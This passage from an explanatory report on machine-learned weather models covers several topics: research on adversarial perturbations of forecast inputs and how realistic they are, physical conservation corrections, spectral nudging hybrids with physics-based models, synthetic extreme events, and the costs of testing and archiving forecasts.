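The researchers stress that the changes were smaller than random noise to which FourCastNet is known to be insensitive. In total size, the global temperature changes were 0.565 times the noise, and the South American changes were 0.105 times the noise. But the noise affected all 20 of the model's variables everywhere, while the attacks concentrated on one. Averaged over only the changed values, the global attack was about 2.5 times as large as the noise (0.565 × √20). The regional attack, which covered about 6% of the grid, was about twice as large as the noise.

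This makes the study weaker evidence of excessive sensitivity than the one on GenCast, because tomorrow's temperature forecast should change if today's temperatures change substantially. The study also didn't test a detector. Its attack avoids abrupt jumps and values outside the normal range, which makes the changes harder to notice on a map, but a comparison with weather stations might still have exposed them.

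### How realistic the attacks are

Both teams assumed that the attacker has full access to the model's adjustable values, which is reasonable for now because developers have published many leading models. Without it, an attacker would have to learn from the model's published forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this type of attack, would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

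The more doubtful assumption is that an attacker has access to the input. Both teams altered the finished analysis, but someone who controlled a satellite could alter only its readings, before data assimilation blends them with other data. Imgrund and colleagues reason that about 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so an average one accounts for about 1% of the observation error, and they kept their changes well below that. They estimated one satellite's influence this way, but did not run false readings through an assimilation system to see how much of the change would remain in the analysis.

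A tampered reading would shift the analysis less where many other observations cover the same place. If an attacker wants to shift the analysis by 0.04 °C and controls one of five equally weighted readings, that reading has to be wrong by 0.2 °C, which would pass as ordinary error. With 100 readings, it has to be wrong by 4 °C, and quality control might reject it, because the checks compare each reading with its neighbours and with the expected value. Oceans and thinly observed regions would therefore be easier targets than Western Europe.

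Timing is another obstacle, because the experiments calculated the changes from a known analysis, while a real attacker would have to send false readings before the centre had produced it. Centres also issue new forecasts several times a day, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues point out that these frequent updates could also help an attacker, because each analysis builds on earlier ones and small changes might accumulate. Models that forecast directly from observations would remove one obstacle, since an attacker could calculate each reading's effect without going through a separate assimilation system.

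Arif and colleagues cite a cyberattack in September 2014 that compromised four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and temporarily interrupted its satellite images. The attack shows that outsiders can break into such systems, but interrupting a data feed is much easier than altering it without anyone noticing.

Physics-based models must also be vulnerable to some extent, because they use the same observations and also amplify small differences. ECMWF looks for the initial changes that grow fastest in its physics-based model and uses them to create its ensemble. An attacker could look for harmful changes in a similar way, although the search takes much less computation with a learned model.

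The GenCast experiments don't show how much of the effect is peculiar to learned models, because they tested only GenCast. Giving the same altered analysis to a physics-based model would help answer this. If a false hurricane appears in both forecasts, the weather itself is sensitive to those changes, but if it appears only in GenCast's, the learned model has a sensitivity that the atmosphere probably lacks. The second result seems more likely, because such small changes produced a rise of 24.6 °C in two days.

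### Whether to delay deployment

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay the large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data sources. They note that the satellites supplying the data belong to countries with partly conflicting interests, and that no weather model yet has a mathematical guarantee against manipulation. Relying only on trusted satellites would reduce the risk but make forecasts less accurate, and someone could still compromise a trusted source.

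They also considered checking a learned forecast against a physics-based one whenever it predicts an extreme event. This could expose a fabricated storm, but an attack that hid a real storm would not trigger the check. Disagreement between the two forecasts would not prove tampering either, because the learned model may have recognised the danger earlier.

The first objection doesn't apply to a centre like ECMWF, which runs both a learned and a physics-based model every day. Its forecasters could notice a storm that is missing from either forecast. The second objection still holds, because the two forecasts often differ without any tampering, and forecasters can't investigate every difference as possible sabotage. Comparing the forecasts also offers less protection if the false observations distort both of them.

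A general delay in adopting learned models would certainly deprive people of the more accurate forecasts these models already provide on most days. It would prevent an attack that no one has yet carried out through a real assimilation system, and the replacement physics-based forecasts depend on the same satellites. The case for waiting is stronger where a learned model would be the only source of warnings, because forecasters there would have no second forecast to compare it with. Before relying on a learned model alone, a weather service should at least test it with falsified readings that have passed through the service's own quality control and data assimilation.

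## Which general remedies work, and what do they cost?

A centre that runs two kinds of model can catch some faults by comparing their forecasts, but the comparison repairs neither model. Some remedies target one kind of failure, for example by hiding inputs at random during training to weaken shortcuts, or by training on ensemble scores to reduce smoothing. Other remedies help with several kinds of failure, and these range from a small change in training to running a second forecasting system.

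### Making the budgets balance

Water that leaves the air as rain has to come from evaporation or from moisture already in the air. Developers can encourage a network to obey such a conservation law by adding a penalty to the training error:

training error = α × violation² + (1 − α) × prediction error²

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) tests such a penalty on a network that estimates convection and should conserve energy, water and two kinds of radiation in each column of air. As the penalty's weight increased, the network conserved these quantities better but became less accurate. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the most accurate prediction breaks a conservation law by 1 unit, and reducing the violation to v adds a prediction error of 1 − v. If training gives the squared violation a weight of α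 and the squared prediction error a weight of 1 − α, their weighted sum is lowest at v = 1 − α. Halving the violation therefore takes a penalty weight of 0.5, and removing it takes a weight of 1, at which point training ignores accuracy.

Beucler and colleagues also built the conservation laws into the network. The network predicts all but four of its more than 200 outputs and calculates those four from the laws. The laws then held to about a billionth of a percent, and the average error stayed within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. The four calculated outputs were less accurate than the rest, though giving them more weight in training can correct this. Conservation matters most in long climate runs, where a network that creates a little energy at every step can add more heat than greenhouse gases do. But they warn that conservation doesn't guarantee good predictions in the tropics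 of a warmer climate.

Global models can use a cruder correction. Suppose that a model predicts 3.00 mm of evaporation a day, averaged over the globe, 2.85 mm of rain and a rise of 0.05 mm in the moisture stored in the air. The budget requires

rain = 3.00 − 0.05 = 2.95 mm

so the program multiplies the rain in every cell by 2.95 / 2.85 = 1.035. A cell with 20 mm now gets 20.7 mm, and a dry cell stays dry. If the 20 mm should have fallen in the next valley, the budget closes exactly while the forecast for both valleys remains wrong.

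Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained the learned model FuXi on a one-degree grid with and without corrections of this kind for dry air, moisture and energy. The corrections reduced violations of the moisture budget at least a millionfold. Accuracy improved most for rain, on a score that sorts each day into dry, light rain or heavy rain. The uncorrected model was about 20% worse than ECMWF's physics-based HRES one and two days ahead. The corrected model was only slightly worse than HRES up to day three and 5 to 7% better after that. Gains for temperature and pressure were smaller and came mostly after day four.

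The rain score improved because the corrected model no longer predicted drizzle in places such as the South Pole. Multiplying the rain by a correction factor can't have removed the drizzle directly, since 0.20 mm times 0.97 is still drizzle. The network probably learned to predict less of it because the corrections were also active during training. The package also resets negative rain to zero, which makes a completely dry cell easier to predict, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of this reset from that of the budgets.

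The corrections lengthened training modestly, from 50 to 60 minutes per pass through the data in the main stage. They can't sharpen a blurred map, because multiplying every cell by the same factor leaves the contrasts as weak as before. They also can't replace a faulty rule. When Clark and colleagues made a climate emulator conserve energy, its response to a warmer sea did not clearly improve.

### Steering a physics-based model

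A method called spectral nudging combines the learned models' skill at large weather patterns with the detail of physics-based models. It splits a weather map into waves of different lengths and, at every time step, pulls only the long waves of the physics-based model towards the learned forecast:

rate of change of X = what the physics gives − (X − X_learned) / τ

If τ = 12 hours and nothing else affects the difference between the two forecasts, it shrinks to 37% of its original size after 12 hours and to 14% after a day.

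Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, steered Canada's global physics-based model towards GraphCast this way. After a few days, GraphCast fully represents only features larger than about 2,500 km, so they steered smaller features very little. Doubling the strength of the steering passed on errors over mountains, while steering too weakly smoothed the result because it averaged two different forecasts.

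*ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) describes a Chinese equivalent that steers the regional typhoon model SHTM towards FuXi. At ECMWF, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues steered the centre's physics-based model towards a special version of AIFS (*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, 2026).

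| | Canada | China (typhoons) | ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | GraphCast | FuXi | AIFS, special version |
| Smallest features steered | about 2,250 km | about 1,000 km | about 2,000 km |
| Heights steered | about 1.5 to 10 km | above about 1.5 km | ground to top of the weather layer |
| Relaxation time τ | 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |

The Canadian test covered about 60 forecasts in each of two seasons. Seven days ahead, steering extended useful forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern by 13 hours in the northern winter and 8 hours in the northern summer. In the Southern Hemisphere, the gain was 22 hours in summer but only 3 in winter. Forecasts of cyclone tracks improved, but forecasts of cyclone strength hardly changed. GraphCast's strongest winds over North America were about 3 metres per second too weak five days ahead, and the hybrid didn't have this fault. *Machine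 Learning (ML)-Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (2025) reports that the Chinese combination predicted typhoons better than either its physics model or its machine-learning model alone.

ECMWF's test is the largest, with daily forecasts over 21 months. The hybrid gained 12 to 18 hours of lead time outside the tropics and up to a day and a half in the tropics. Busts, six-day forecasts whose pressure pattern barely resembles the real one, fell from 32 to 17 over Europe, North America and East Asia together, although bad forecasts on neighbouring days may share one cause. Errors for extreme temperatures fell by up to 9%. For heavy rain, the hybrid was up to 5% better over hills and mountains in summer and slightly but not significantly worse in winter.

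Most of these gains come from the learned model, AIFS, which on its own had about as few busts as the hybrid. AIFS also did better than the hybrid on rain and near-surface temperature, and was about a day ahead in the tropics. The hybrid did better on cyclone strength and, up to day five, on near-surface wind. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends the method to ensembles, and Polichtchouk and colleagues report that the learned ensemble again does better in the tropics.

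Another reason Canada built a hybrid is that current learned models predict too few variables for its forecasters, while the physics-based half still supplies all of them (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026). The agency announced in May 2026 that the hybrid was operational, after more than a year of test runs alongside the old system. It had said that the hybrid would make its six-day forecasts as accurate as its earlier five-day ones, according to CHAT News Today's *Environment Canada to use AI in new weather forecasting model* (2026). The 2024 test found about half that gain in the Northern Hemisphere, though the agency has since trained its own version of GraphCast on Canadian analyses.

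### What steering costs

Steering increased the computation needed for ECMWF's physics-based forecast by 13%, which is little for a centre that already runs one. But the hybrid still requires the full physics-based forecast, which is the obstacle for a country without a supercomputer. Learned models are attractive there because they need little computation, and the hybrid loses that advantage.

The learned half also needs regular retraining. When Polichtchouk and colleagues left the three most recent years out of its final training stage, the hybrid's accuracy fell by up to 10%. Steering can hide faults in the physics. When the team changed the convection scheme in a way known to worsen the large-scale forecast, steering roughly halved the damage to winds and temperatures higher in the atmosphere. A smaller fault might have escaped notice, so developers still have to test the physics-based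 model on its own.

The largest gap is in the first three days, when people act on most warnings. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing global weather prediction at ECCC using spectral-nudging-based hybrid NWP-MLWP modelling*, report negligible gains there and small ones near the ground at all lead times. Improving early forecasts would require steering smaller features, which a model trained on squared error blurs. They therefore retrained their version of GraphCast with a changed error measure. Let F be the size of the predicted features relative to the real ones, and r the correlation between them. For features of a given size, the two measures are proportional to

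ordinary squared error = (1 − F)² + 2F(1 − r)

adjusted error = (1 − F)² + 2(1 − r), for F up to 1

The ordinary measure lets a model reduce the penalty for misplaced features by shrinking F. The adjusted one removes that reward. For r = 0.6:

| Forecast | Ordinary squared error | Adjusted error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk, F = 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Full strength, F = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The hybrid steered towards the retrained model, down to features of about 1,000 km, had errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based system on days two to five. But it did up to 10% worse than the first hybrid from about day three in winter and day six in summer. The Canadian team therefore intends it for short-range forecasts.

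A simpler kind of hybrid keeps the physics-based model unchanged and corrects its output. If forecasts for a mountain valley have been 2 °C too warm on clear winter nights, a learned correction subtracts 2 °C on such nights. Messori and colleagues count such corrections, together with steering, among the remedies with the largest and most consistent gains for extreme weather. However, many of the studies they reviewed compare the hybrid only with the uncorrected physics-based forecast. To show that the physics helps, a study would also have to correct a learned forecast in the same way. The correction has to be relearned when the physics-based model is upgraded. If the upgrade removes the warm bias, the old correction makes the forecast 2 °C too cold.

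### Adding extremes that never happened

If a model fails on storms stronger than any in its training data, developers can simulate such storms with a physics-based model and add them to that data. According to a press release on *Forecasting the Unseen*, an article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and two colleagues, as few as five simulated cases can substantially improve a learned model's forecasts of such events (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The release doesn't report error figures or whether false alarms increased.

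Five cases lasting five days each would add only 100 six-hourly snapshots to the roughly 57,000 in GraphCast's training data, or less than 0.2%. With ordinary training, they would barely affect the average error. They could help if the developers repeat them often or give them extra weight, or if the model has already learned to predict weaker storms and needs only a small adjustment.

Giving extremes extra weight in training can make a network overestimate their probability. Suppose extreme storms make up 1% of real cases but 10% of the training data. The odds of an extreme storm are then 1 to 9 in the training data instead of 1 to 99, which is 11 times too high. A network that learns these odds perfectly will forecast a true risk of 5% as about 37%. Developers can correct the probabilities afterwards if they know how rare the added storms really are, but this rarity is hardest to estimate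 for unprecedented events.

Finding the storms also takes a lot of computing time. An event that happens once in 1,000 years turns up about five times in 5,000 simulated years. Hassanzadeh's group uses an algorithm to link the learned and physics-based models, because physics-based simulations alone would take too long. One established way to save time is to stop simulations that are heading towards ordinary weather and make slightly altered copies of those heading towards an extreme. If a once-in-1,000 event requires three stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, the program only has to find a one-in-ten event three times. The simulated storms also have the physics-based model's errors, such as hurricanes that are too weak.

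### Warning that an input is unfamiliar

A model that can't handle an input could at least warn its user. Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability does this for maps made with machine learning. The method treats each case as a point whose coordinates are the model's inputs, scaled to comparable units and weighted by their importance to the model. It then calculates

dissimilarity = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

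It calculates the same ratio for each training case, comparing that case only with cases from other cross-validation groups. The limit is the largest of these ratios, excluding outliers. If a new case's ratio is above the limit, the model's test score can't be relied on for that prediction.

In the invented warming record from earlier, sea temperature and CO2 rise together, so if both are scaled from 0 to 1, all the training cases lie on a diagonal line. A case with a warm sea (1) and the original CO2 level (0) is within the range of each input, so checking the inputs separately would not flag it. But it is 0.71 from the line, while two training cases are on average about 0.47 apart. The ratio of these distances gives a dissimilarity of 1.5, far above the values for neighbouring points on the line, so the method flags the case.

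Weighting inputs by importance can prevent that alarm. A model that attributes all the warming to CO2 gives sea temperature an importance of zero. The new case has the same CO2 level as the start of the record, so its dissimilarity is zero, and the user gets no alert that the model will predict no warming. The method therefore offers little protection against a faulty strategy that ignores the relevant input. Setting the weights by physical knowledge instead of the model's own rules would avoid this.

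The method suits models with a few dozen inputs, like the forest map of central Africa. GraphCast takes in about 470 million numbers, and no two global weather states are close in all of them, so ordinary days are almost as far from their nearest neighbour as unusual ones. Developers would first have to compress the weather into a few features, and the warning would miss anything the compression leaves out.

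A learned ensemble bases the spread of its members on what followed similar inputs in the training data, so its spread for an unfamiliar input is an extrapolation. The evidence on whether that extrapolation is reliable is mixed. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that even learned ensembles with good scores on local records could give such records too much or too little total probability. Separovic and colleagues tested FourCastNet 3 over the summer of 2022 and found that it distinguished between weather situations much better than Canada's physics-based ensemble, but was overconfident for the first three to four days. They attribute the overconfidence to the test setup, which started every member from the same analysis. A user could correct this misuse by starting the members from varied analyses, although Separovic and colleagues expect that to reduce accuracy somewhat.

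Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the invented record, models that fitted the past equally well predicted anything from 0 to 4 K of warming, a clear sign of trouble. But if every network starts training from zero, they all predict 1.06 K. Real networks start from random values and differ more, but they share their training data. The learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to miss the same records, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is safe.

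### Testing before use, and who would pay

In March 2026, Nath and co-authors proposed a way to test whether a model can forecast kinds of events absent from its training data. Researchers would retrain the model without famous extreme events and then have it forecast them, much as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. They would also have to remove similar events elsewhere. A second model, trained without an equal number of ordinary days, would show how much of any drop in skill comes from having less data. Researchers would have to train both models more than once, because two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models.

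The training times that Sha and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of the cost. The main stage took 170 passes of about 50 minutes each, or 142 hours. The later stage took 12 passes of at most 16 hours each, or up to 192 hours. Together they took about two weeks on 32 graphics processors, or 10,700 processor-hours. If a processor-hour costs 2 dollars, one training run costs about 21,000 dollars, and three runs of each model cost about 130,000. Training GraphCast, which has a finer grid, took about twice as many processor-hours per run.

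A large weather service could afford this, and Canada's already trains its own version of GraphCast on ERA5. A service that only adds a final round of training to a published model can't run the test, even if it could afford to, because the published model was already trained on data that includes the event. If a company keeps its training code private, only that company can retrain the model, and a buyer can at most make the test results a condition of the contract.

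Shared benchmarks such as Extreme Weather Bench need no retraining. Once somebody has assembled the cases and the scoring program, each developer only has to run the forecasts. But scoring models only on famous disasters rewards those that predict disasters too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma, so the benchmark also needs days when a disaster threatened but didn't happen. Somebody also has to keep adding new events, because the training data of a model trained up to last year already includes most of the listed disasters.

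Open archives of past forecasts would let outsiders do much of the checking. Van Velthoven and colleagues chose which models to compare partly by what was available. They downloaded the forecasts of two ensembles but had to generate those of the other three themselves. The WeatherNext 2 archive for 2022 held no forecasts started in December 2021, so the team had to drop the first ten days of January. They call for open archives to make such comparisons reproducible.

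Storing the data needed for a study like theirs costs almost nothing. On a 1.5-degree grid of 29,040 points, two variables at four lead times, for 50 members and 710 dates, come to about 8 billion numbers, or 33 gigabytes. A full archive of a 50-member ensemble on GraphCast's grid, with 80 variables, 20 lead times and two forecasts a day, fills about 240 terabytes a year. Centres and companies that already run these ensembles could publish the small archive immediately and keep the full one only for periods around extreme events and false alarms.
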